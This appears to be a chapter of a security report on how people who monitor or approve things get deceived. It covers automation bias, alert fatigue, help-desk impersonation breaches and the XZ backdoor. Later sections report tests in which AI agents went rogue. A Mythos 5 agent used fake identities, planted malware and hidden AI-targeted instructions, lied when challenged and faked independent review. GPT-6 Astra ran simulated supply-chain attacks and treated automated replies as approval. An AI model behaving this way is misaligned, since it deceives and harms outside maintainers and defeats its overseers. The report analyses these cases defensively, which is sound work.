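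The best-known result leaked in 2015, when ABC News reported that screeners working for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had failed 67 of 70 tests. Officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. Over 70 tests, chance alone could not explain a 96% failure rate if the screeners were performing well. But in one of the failed tests, an alarm went off as intended and an officer then missed, during a pat-down, the fake explosive taped to the investigator's back, so the figure is not a miss rate for people watching a screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* stretches the evidence when it cites 95% as the miss rate of baggage screeners looking for rare targets.

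The official results remain secret. Roth (2015), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that he could not discuss them in public. The Washington Times (2015) reported that he had found "layers of security simply missing" in tests at eight airports, and his investigators blamed technology and procedures as well as human error. Another round of tests in 2017 found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* repeats an ABC source's estimate that about 80% of those tests failed, but the source was anonymous and describing a secret report.

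These numbers do not form a trend, because the airports, hidden objects and methods may all have differed. They also omit false alarms, so a screener who stopped every passenger would have passed every test. A failure rate alone cannot show whether screeners were unable to recognise the threats or were under pressure to keep the queue moving.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016), which audits federal agencies, recommended that the TSA collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and analyse them nationally. In a later review of tests up to March 2018, GAO noted that the TSA had itself found deficiencies in its covert testing in 2015. An AI company that tests its monitors with staged incidents would face the same problem, since a poorly designed test can produce reassuring but uninformative results.

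### Automation bias

Most monitors now see a stream that software has already sorted, and they tend to follow the software without checking it enough. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Suppose a tool screens an AI agent's actions and marks the suspicious ones. The monitor makes an error of omission by overlooking a harmful action because the tool didn't mark it, and an error of commission by approving a harmful action because the tool wrongly described it as routine maintenance.

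Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review distinguished complacency, meaning reliance on automation, from the tendency to adopt its advice without checking it independently, and explained both by how people allocate their attention. Busy people pay the least attention to tasks that already seem to be handled.

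When a human monitor trusts a software filter too much, an attacker may only have to fool the software. Suppose the filter misses 5% of attacks and the monitor, working alone, would miss 20%. If the two checks were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. But if the monitor's trust in the filter leads them to miss 80% of the attacks it fails to mark, 4% get through, compared with 5% for the filter alone.

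The strength of the bias depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of those nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence or none. The survey suggests that online workers had no incentive to check the advice properly, but experts also know more, so these comparisons cannot separate the effects of motivation and knowledge. Both may matter for a monitor who has expert knowledge but must hurry through hundreds of alerts.

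Accountability probably matters for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface design. It also suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Such training would have to cover the particular mistakes a tool makes, because a general warning that software can be wrong gives a monitor no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

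*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI advice, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A monitor can check an explanation that points to the exact line of a log, but a fluent paragraph about why an action is safe may only make the monitor more confident.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. This takes more time, since the person has to do the work the tool was meant to save, so it suits a small number of serious decisions better than a continuous stream.

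### Experiments with current AI assistants

Fluent language models make it harder to tell whether people are showing automation bias or responding to a good argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two by comparing AI advisers with human ones. Its analysis covers 263 people who made decisions while either GPT-5 or another participant tried to persuade them. In four introductory rounds, the adviser argued for the correct answer either every time or only half the time. Comparing the groups can show whether people forgive an AI's early mistakes more readily than a person's.

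*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes another way to separate the bias from ordinary error. The measure counts only cases in which a person first reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the AI's wrong one, which excludes mistakes the person would have made anyway. It may understate the bias in workplaces, where people often see the advice before forming a view and so have no correct answer to abandon. The study also notes that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure strengthens the bias.

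Reliance on AI can also affect opinions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their text and their own opinions shifted towards the views the model suggested. An outside evaluator who drafts a safety finding with an AI assistant could be influenced in the same way, even without asking it for a verdict.

Replacing the human monitor with an AI model might not solve the problem. *Trusting the Tool* applies the same ideas to language models that search code for vulnerabilities, and tests whether they rely too heavily on older scanning software when it reports that code is safe.

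### Too many alerts

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks, often get more alerts than the analysts can read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes much of this overload to the rarity of attacks, which makes most alarms false. Most of the help-desk attendant's challenges were false alarms for the same reason. The researcher Axelsson described this problem in detection software more than two decades ago.

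Suppose software checks a million events a day, of which ten are hostile. If it catches nearly all ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, or 100 for every real attack. At five minutes per alert, three analysts on eight-hour shifts can read 288 alerts a day. Unless they can tell in advance which alerts matter, they won't open the alerts for about seven of the ten attacks.

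In this example, the analysts could judge every alert they read correctly and still miss most of the attacks, and training them to judge better would not help with the alerts they never reach. The survey therefore measures the share of alerts that get no decision separately from the share that analysts judge wrongly. An attacker benefits from a long queue and may be able to make it longer.

The alerts that analysts do reach may lead them to expect false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues put "99% false positives" in the title of a study of analysts' views on security alarms. The figure reflects analysts' impressions, not a measured rate for the industry. Still, people who expect nearly every alarm to be false have the same reason to raise their thresholds as Wolfe's observers did. People who approve an AI agent's requests all day could develop a similar habit.

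Analysts often quiet a noisy alarm by adding an exception for a known harmless activity. This saves time, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An attack that fits an old exception produces no alert for even a rested and attentive analyst to notice.

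## Case reports of breaches that began with a manipulated employee

Security firms that investigate break-ins regularly publish counts of how the intruders got in, which show roughly how common manipulation is among successful attacks. For a few breaches, regulators' findings, court filings or testimony are detailed enough to reconstruct what the attacker asked for and what the employee did. These cases are more useful than the counts for working out which check failed and why.

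### How often breaches begin with manipulation

Intruders get in through software flaws more often than by telephone. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's incident response firm Mandiant, reports that 32% of the intrusions the firm investigated in 2025 began with such flaws, compared with 11% for voice phishing and 6% for email phishing, which was down from 14% a year earlier. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, links the change to better automated filters, which stop emails but not conversations. Voice phishing seems to have kept growing. Hurley (2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike saw voice phishing incidents double between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

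Other counts differ, sometimes by a lot. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches, gives almost the same share for software flaws but a much larger one for phishing. Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos, another incident response team, found phishing in 37% of its cases from the third quarter of 2026. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant's own figures are very different when it counts only attacks on cloud services.

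| Cases counted | Calls or invented scenarios | Phishing | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, all investigations, 2025 | 11% (voice phishing) | 6% (email only) | 32% |
| Mandiant, cloud cases (SecurityWeek) | 23% (voice phishing) | 15% (email only) | 6% |
| Verizon, late 2024 to late 2025 | 6% (pretexting) | 16% | 31% |
| Cisco Talos, third quarter of 2026 (Help Net Security) | No separate figure | 37% | 33% |

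Mandiant and Verizon disagree partly because they classify attacks differently. Mandiant separates telephone calls from emails, while Verizon separates phishing from pretexting. Verizon defines pretexting as building trust through an invented scenario, often by voice but also by email or text message. A caller who poses as a technician and sends an employee to a fake login page could therefore count as voice phishing in Mandiant's report and as phishing or pretexting in Verizon's.

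The firms also see different victims. Mandiant counts only its own investigations, and its 11% leaves out those in which it could not identify how the intruder got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Verizon pools data from almost a hundred contributors, and the web page for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) lists police forces, law firms and insurers among them. A few busy gangs can also change the figures. SecurityWeek attributes the high share of voice phishing in the cloud cases largely to two groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. The share of Talos cases involving phishing rose from about a third in one quarter to over half in the next, then fell to 37%, according to Cisco Talos (2026).

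The published shares of breaches that began with manipulation are probably somewhat too low, because one gang often breaks in and passes the access to a second. If the first gang got in by persuading an employee to install a fake browser update, the second gang's attack may be counted as a "prior compromise", a category that accounts for 10% of Mandiant's cases. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

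Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but that figure is far too high as an estimate of manipulation because it includes ordinary mistakes by staff.

These figures are all shares of successful attacks, so they don't measure how likely an attempt is to succeed. Verizon's data on simulated attacks comes closer to measuring that. The median success rate in those simulations was 40% higher for calls and text messages than for emails. The figure for calls and texts comes from only 35 campaigns, though, and people who fall for a harmless text message might still refuse a request to reset somebody's password.

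### Callers who pose as the help desk

In July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of public figures and cryptocurrency firms and promised to double any bitcoin that people sent them. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings that October. The hackers had telephoned Twitter employees and claimed to work in the company's IT department (Cooley, 2020). Four employees gave up their login details, and the hackers stole more than $118,000 worth of bitcoin from the public, according to Orrick's *NYDFS urges regulating social media companies following hacks* (2020).

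The pretext was convincing because it matched a problem the employees had. They all worked through a VPN, an encrypted connection to the company's network, and it failed often enough that they were used to needing help with it. SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials* explains that the callers offered this help and directed employees to a copy of the VPN login page. The callers had also looked up employees' job titles and duties. A real technician was about as likely as an attacker to call about VPN trouble, so the subject of the call gave employees almost no reason to challenge it.

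Some employees were suspicious and reported the calls, according to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* (2020). Their reports did not stop the hackers, who needed to fool only a few people. The regulator used the case to argue for stricter rules for social media companies, so it had a reason to stress Twitter's weaknesses. But Twitter itself had confirmed that the attack involved social engineering.

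In several of the cases that Talos handled in the third quarter of 2026, attackers posing as IT support contacted employees by telephone, email or Microsoft Teams and persuaded them to share control of their computers. One of these sessions ended in ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. The Talos researcher Aliza Johnson told Help Net Security that the attackers appeared to know employees' names and email addresses and roughly how IT support works, but that there was no clear evidence of deeper research. Talos could not always establish what the attackers had said, so some may have known more.

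The callers also contacted people in a variety of roles, and Johnson concluded that they were looking for anyone who would let them in. In one case the victim made the call, after a fake browser warning displayed a support number. An AI company that gives extra protection only to its senior engineers would leave most of its staff open to this approach, and an attacker may need only an ordinary employee's computer to start looking for a more powerful account.

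These callers need so little information partly because identity checks mostly run in one direction. Help desks have ways to verify an employee, such as security questions, but an employee who gets a call from the help desk often has no similar way to verify the caller. The caller only has to pass as someone from a department that most employees have never met, not as a particular person.

Companies that know about help-desk impersonation can still fall for it. On 17 August 2026, researchers at the security company ReliaQuest publicly warned that ShinyHunters was impersonating help desks and IT staff. Five days later, callers posing as a named member of ReliaQuest's security team phoned several of its employees. One employee entered a password on a fake login page and approved the login on their phone, according to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee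 falls for social engineering attack* (2026).

The login opened the dashboard from which employees launch their applications. ReliaQuest says the intruders could see the dashboard but not open any applications, because its systems accept connections only from devices the company already trusts. ShinyHunters disputes this and published screenshots that appear to show the inside of an employee's login account. But ReliaQuest had admitted that the intruders got that access, so the screenshots do not show that they got any further. Each side benefits if its own version is believed, because ReliaQuest sells security and ShinyHunters makes money from threats that victims have to take seriously.

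If the company's account is right, the employee made the same kind of mistake as the four at Twitter, with far milder consequences. The device check did not depend on anyone noticing that the caller was lying.

### Callers who pose as employees

The other common approach is to call the help desk and pretend to be an employee. Clorox, an American cleaning products company, alleges that intruders entered its network this way on 11 August 2023, and that Cognizant, the contractor running its help desk, let them in. Clorox sued in July 2025, seeking $380 million in damages plus punitive damages. Cognizant denies responsibility.

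The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes Clorox's allegation that the help desk gave a caller new passwords without checking who was calling. That day, the help desk also allegedly reset the employee's multi-factor authentication several times and changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes. The caller then allegedly did the same with the account of an IT security employee, which had broader access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing.

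According to Clorox, its procedure required attendants to use an online verification tool or, if that was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. After a reset, they also had to email the employee and the manager. Clorox alleges that the help desk did none of this. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the suit includes partial transcripts of three calls. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it had reasonably performed, and that Clorox's own security was inept.

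If the allegations are true, the caller hardly had to persuade anyone. Help desks reset passwords routinely, and a written rule could not help an attendant who never thought to apply it, as truth-default theory describes. Clorox's systems also evidently let an attendant reset a password without completing the check.

The emails could have worked even if the attendant suspected nothing, because the real employee would have known they had not asked for a new password. Honest users also request several resets of one account in a day much less often than they request just one, so software could have flagged the repeated resets without judging how any caller sounded.

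An attendant who asks the right questions can still let in an impostor. In April 2025, someone impersonated an employee of the Co-op, a British retailer, and got the employee's account reset by answering several security questions correctly. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital information officer, described the attack to Parliament's Business and Trade Sub-Committee in July (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Clorox's backup questions might have failed in the same way, since they asked for a username and a manager's name, which an outsider can often find out.

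The intruder began misusing the Co-op account about an hour after the reset. According to Elsey, the company's software detected the misuse within minutes, restricted the account and alerted his team. The attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, and the company had to rebuild about 40 key pieces of equipment. But Co-op prevented them from deploying ransomware, and its shops stayed open.

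Marks & Spencer, a larger British retailer, fared worse. Attackers got in on 17 April through what its chairman, Archie Norman, called sophisticated impersonation, which partly involved a third party. The company noticed two days later. It estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance. The delay may have contributed to the damage, but Marks & Spencer also had old, interconnected computer systems and did a third of its clothing and home business online, so the two cases do not show how much of the loss earlier detection would have prevented.

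Norman told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker had to be lucky with only one of them. Even if only one person in 1,000 would comply with a well-prepared caller, that would be 50 people, and no training programme is likely to find and change them all. However, his description of the impersonation as sophisticated is hard to assess. He said the impostor had a real person's details but did not describe the conversation, and a chairman has good reason to prefer this explanation to a careless reset.

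The Co-op was attacked eight days after Marks & Spencer. Marks & Spencer had told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre how the attackers got in so that the centre could warn other retailers, and Norman said he hoped the Co-op had been alerted. The Co-op's executives testified that they knew from media reports that Marks & Spencer was in trouble, but did not know what the attackers were doing. The two companies spoke only after the Co-op had contained its own attack. As at Arizona State University's journalism school, but on a national scale, the people who knew about the attack could not warn the next target in time.

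In July 2025, police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on the two companies and the department store Harrods, according to Krebs on Security's *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (2025). Investigators have linked the attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose English-speaking group known for impersonating employees and contractors when contacting help desks. Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026) reports that two men arrested in that investigation pleaded guilty in June 2026 to a 2024 attack on Transport for London. That was a separate attack, so their pleas do not establish who manipulated whom at the retailers.

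Krebs on Security also connects one of the two men to a trade in fraudulent "emergency data requests". Technology companies sometimes give police a customer's details without a court order when a life is at risk. The fraudsters sent such requests from hacked police and government email accounts. Checking the sender's address would not have exposed the fraud, because the address was real, and an employee who insisted on a court order would have risked someone dying in the meantime. Any company that makes exceptions for emergencies, including one that can shut down or unlock an AI system at short notice, faces the same difficulty.

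Teaching staff to refuse such requests is harder than teaching them to recognise a suspicious email. Verizon's full report, as quoted by Keepnet (2026), points out that attendants would have to learn to stop being helpful only when the caller is an attacker. Attendants have no sign of a caller's intentions as visible as an external email address. Keepnet sells training, so it has an interest in the problem, but the same difficulty appeared in the lie-detection experiments.

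### Support staff who take bribes

Care can help support agents recognise impostors, but it does not stop an agent who wants to help the attacker. In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customers' personal data. The criminals then demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet, and Coinbase refused to pay.

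The data the agents stole was useful for social engineering against customers, although nobody had tricked the agents themselves. A caller who knows someone's address and account balance sounds like an employee of the company that holds the account.

Training in how to spot impostors would not have stopped these agents. Limits on how many records one agent can open would apply whether the agent had been bribed or deceived, so a company can set them without knowing which threat it faces. The same reasoning applies to evaluators and engineers at AI companies, because an attacker who cannot trick them can offer them money instead.

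### The attacks that nobody reports

In nearly every published case, the employee complied, which makes it difficult to learn from these cases what makes a caller successful. Suppose attackers make 1,000 calls claiming to be from IT support and 1,000 claiming to be from a supplier, and ten of each succeed. If most of the published cases involve IT support, readers will conclude that it is the more dangerous pretext, although both worked equally well. To compare success rates, researchers would also need records of the calls that failed, which companies seldom publish.

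Hurley describes a near miss at DirecTech, a company that manages other firms' computer systems. Someone impersonating the chief executive sent emails, then phoned the front desk to ask for $500 in gift cards. According to Danielle Lemons, the company's vice president of operations, the receptionist was ready to buy them. DirecTech has since introduced a call-back rule for verifying callers. Companies usually have no reason to disclose such an attempt, and even less reason when the employee refuses at once.

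Many successful attacks also stay private. Norman told the committee that, according to his advisers, two other large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. The claim is secondhand and he named neither company, but it fits his support for a law requiring companies to report serious attacks.

The published cases probably overrepresent extortion, because extortionists announce themselves. Mandiant found that in 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the breach from the attackers. Spies have no reason to tell their victims, and in the espionage cases Mandiant investigated, the intruders had been inside for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all its cases. Someone who manipulated an engineer to copy a model's weights would behave more like a spy than an extortionist, so the published record is a particularly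 poor guide to how often this happens.

### AI companies as targets

Very little is public about attempts to manipulate the staff of AI companies. The clearest account comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group had sent phishing emails to its employees' work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a malicious file. OpenAI said its security systems had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes, so the case provides no evidence of how those employees would have responded.

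Technology companies made up 17% of the victims in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, ahead of financial companies at 14.6%, according to Kutscher. These figures add only a little evidence about AI companies, because the technology category is much broader than AI and the figures depend on who hires Mandiant. Kutscher also says that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

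Attackers have also shown interest in the AI tools that other companies use. In one of Talos's cases from the third quarter of 2026, an intruder got into a Mac through a disguised malicious application and searched it for login details for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Talos found no sign that anyone used the login details. Stolen access to a coding agent could still be valuable, because the agent may have permission to read and change its user's code.

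Some attackers get access by deceiving recruiters into hiring them. Talos describes an employee who was hired under false credentials and installed two AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, on the employer's systems. The investigators found no malicious activity or theft, but the employee could copy code and connect to databases. Mandiant handled many cases of North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities and had gone undetected for a median of 122 days. An AI company that hires remote engineers could be deceived in the same way, and the impostor would then have a colleague's access without having to manipulate anyone else.

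## Case reports of pressure on people who approve code

Volunteers who run public software projects can gradually give someone they know only through messages the access a colleague would have, whereas a company that hires an impostor grants it in one decision. Each project has one or more maintainers, who decide which proposed changes enter the shared code. If a maintainer merges a malicious change, it can reach everyone who installs the software. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack.

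Two attempts to manipulate maintainers left unusually detailed public records. In one, which came to light in 2024, an attacker spent more than two years gaining control of the compression program XZ Utils. In the other, in July 2026, an AI agent spent about a day and a half trying to get malicious code into a small public project.

### How a contributor took over XZ Utils

XZ Utils compresses files. Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other versions of Linux also loaded part of it into the program that lets people log in remotely. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils alone, as an unpaid hobby.

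Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's maintainer, Collin, a small, harmless change. More changes followed that still seem fine in retrospect. In April 2022, a second account complained that Jia Tan's work was taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of the changes. During June, this account and a third repeatedly told him that the project was stagnating and should have a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the work was unpaid. One of the accounts expressed sympathy, then used his answer as another reason for him to hand over control.

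By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. By the end of December, Jia Tan could add changes without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). The malicious code followed in February 2024, hidden in the project's test files. This backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

The accounts that complained were probably fakes. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data from breaches. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it does not show who controlled the accounts.

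### Why patience and apparent agreement worked

Jia Tan's pretext was hard to detect because the help was real. A tired maintainer needs a competent helper, and months of good work are strong evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of good intentions, because an attacker who wants control of a project also has reason to do good work. Collin could have examined each early change perfectly and found nothing wrong.

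Collin also broke no rule. Milgram's participants and Hofling's nurses had some sign that the request was improper, but sharing a project with a reliable contributor is normal and often sensible. The complaints made caution look like neglect of the project's users, so he could not have refused without feeling that he was letting people down.

Duo, a security news site, reports that researchers saw this pressure as a critical part of the attack. The dates leave some doubt about how much it contributed. On 19 May 2022, nearly three weeks before either account called for a new maintainer, Collin first wrote that Jia Tan might have a bigger role. Collin cited his own lack of time. Even without the later complaints, he might have shared control, perhaps more slowly.

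Fake supporters work because agreement between independent people is normally good evidence. Suppose an independent reviewer would endorse 90% of harmless changes and 30% of malicious ones. One endorsement then triples the odds that a change is harmless, and three independent endorsements multiply them by 27. If one attacker controls all three accounts, the endorsements will arrive whatever the code contains, so they should not affect the odds. Fake supporters therefore add social pressure and can also mislead a maintainer who reasons carefully but wrongly assumes that the accounts belong to different people.

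Becoming a maintainer put Jia Tan, the attacker, in a position to explain away later warnings. In early March 2024, a tool that looks for memory errors began reporting faults caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox describes as an effective misdirection, and then quietly changed the backdoor so that the errors would stop.

The attacker also used apparent agreement to influence the volunteers who decide which release of XZ goes into each version of Linux. On 25 March, someone using the name Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt the newest release, and other accounts with no history elsewhere supported the request. Debian adopted it two days later.

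### How slow logins exposed the backdoor

According to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund was investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should, not reviewing XZ. He traced the delay to XZ and privately warned Debian on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the first release that contained the backdoor. Debian withdrew the new version of XZ the same day. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

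Discovering the backdoor took skill and luck, but it did not depend on anyone doubting Jia Tan. If the backdoor had run a little faster, Freund would have had no delay to investigate. In late February, a developer had proposed an unrelated change to Linux that would have defeated the attack, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that this made the attacker rush. The errors in the first release are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

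Two open-source bodies, OpenSSF and OpenJS, soon jointly warned other projects that similar attempts to take over projects through social engineering had already targeted JavaScript software, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. XZ was therefore probably not an isolated case. Removing the backdoor has also taken longer than finding it. In August 2025, researchers at the security firm Binarly still found it in a dozen ready-made Debian packages on a public download site. Debian declined to remove them because it regarded them as historical.

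### An AI agent with two accounts

The agent that targeted a maintainer in 2026 was taking a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated company network, and ran this security challenge 122 times. In ten of the runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

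Most of the 19 were part of one agent's continuous effort rather than separate attacks. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, but The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions, so these results don't allow a fair comparison between the models.

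In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found a real project whose name matched a keyword. The agent wrongly concluded that malicious code in a related project would eventually reach the simulated network. It researched the maintainers, created false identities and proposed a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware.

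When an outsider warned publicly that the change was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote its earlier work to look harmless. The agent then used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found no problem. A summary of the agent's reasoning, which the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report, shows that the agent planned to delay this comment so that the support would look independent. It also used the first account to thank the second for checking.

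The agent also sent emails and files to two maintainers under invented names, and planted hidden instructions for the AI tools that help developers handle incoming requests. After GitHub, which hosted the projects, suspended one account, an agent appealed to have it restored, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

### The student who raised the alarm

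The outsider was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He warned the maintainer of the myNetwork project that the proposed change contained malware. He did not realise that he was arguing with an AI agent, and when both accounts contradicted him, he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it contained malware. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

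Although two accounts supported the agent's change and only Demir opposed it, his warning was worth more because he and the maintainer could check it in the code. Levine also advises interviewers to rely on what they can check when someone might be lying. Milgram's results suggest that one person's open objection also makes it easier for another to refuse, though nobody has reported whether the maintainer would have refused without the warning.

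Checking the agent's scripts was also risky. When a suspicious outsider tested one, the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment where the script ran. The same test on an ordinary work computer could have let the agent achieve its goal.

AISI discovered the activity separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious proposal and stopped all the runs within an hour. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it happened. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent in the most serious run kept attacking until it used up its allowance of text. Demir and the maintainer had kept the code out without help from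 AISI.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

### How far the test conditions explain the behaviour

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Ordinary customers cannot use the models in this form. Willison found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising under these two conditions.

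Some agents also had faulty instructions, which put the intended route to the solution out of bounds and made the task look impossible. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with the faulty instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden route. But the faults don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

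The instructions also did not tell agents to leave real people alone. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier concludes that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them. This reading of the instructions is reasonable but narrow. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and GitHub confirmed that some of its actions violated the site's terms of service. The distinction makes little difference to a maintainer, who faces the same false identities and malware whether the agent disobeyed an order or exploited a gap in one.

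### Did the agent know the people were real?

In its first report, AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

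An honest mistake therefore doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. If the model had simply misunderstood its surroundings, its direct answers about harm should have matched its behaviour more closely. A monitor who reads an agent's reasoning and accepts its claim that "these people are simulated" may also dismiss a real attack as part of an exercise.

Anthropic had promised an in-depth analysis in August, and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day as AISI's study. Its researchers restarted the original run from a chosen point and let different models continue. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reported that Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83% of its replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic said the safeguards on its general-release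 models would have flagged the behaviour.

Both organisations found that newer models did much less of this, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised a test. The difference matters to maintainers because better training should carry over to the real world, while caution during tests might not. Mythos 5, by contrast, seems to have been more willing to attack because it believed it was in a test.

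AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That review was still to come in late October.

### A later test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI reported a similar tendency in an OpenAI model in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI used language models to simulate everything the tested model encountered, including the internet and its users, so no action could reach a real person. The developers' filters were again off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed, local systems.

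Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a case in which the model used the combination that had worked at XZ. It sent harmless contributions first, then added supporting comments from other false identities, and the reviewer approved the malicious code. The reviewer was simulated too, so the approval is evidence of what the model will try, not of how often a person would agree. AISI adds that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

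GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agent may treat a person's vague answer to an approval prompt the same way, even if nobody manipulated the person and they didn't intend to approve anything.

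### Cost, patience and scale

The XZ attacker needed about 14 months to get direct access to the code and another 14 to use it, while the AISI agent's most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent's approach was easier to start but harder to finish, because it asked strangers to accept its code without having earned their trust, and a careful reader caught it. The XZ attacker persuaded the maintainer to share control, so most of the malicious work needed nobody's approval.

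Speed would still help an attacker who can keep trying after failures, just as it helps a caller who can try one help-desk attendant after another. An agent could also combine the two methods by making useful contributions to many projects at once and waiting, so its operator might not have to choose where to spend two years of effort, as a human attacker does. Neither case shows an AI agent sustaining such a campaign for months, and the AISI agent chose its target by mistake.

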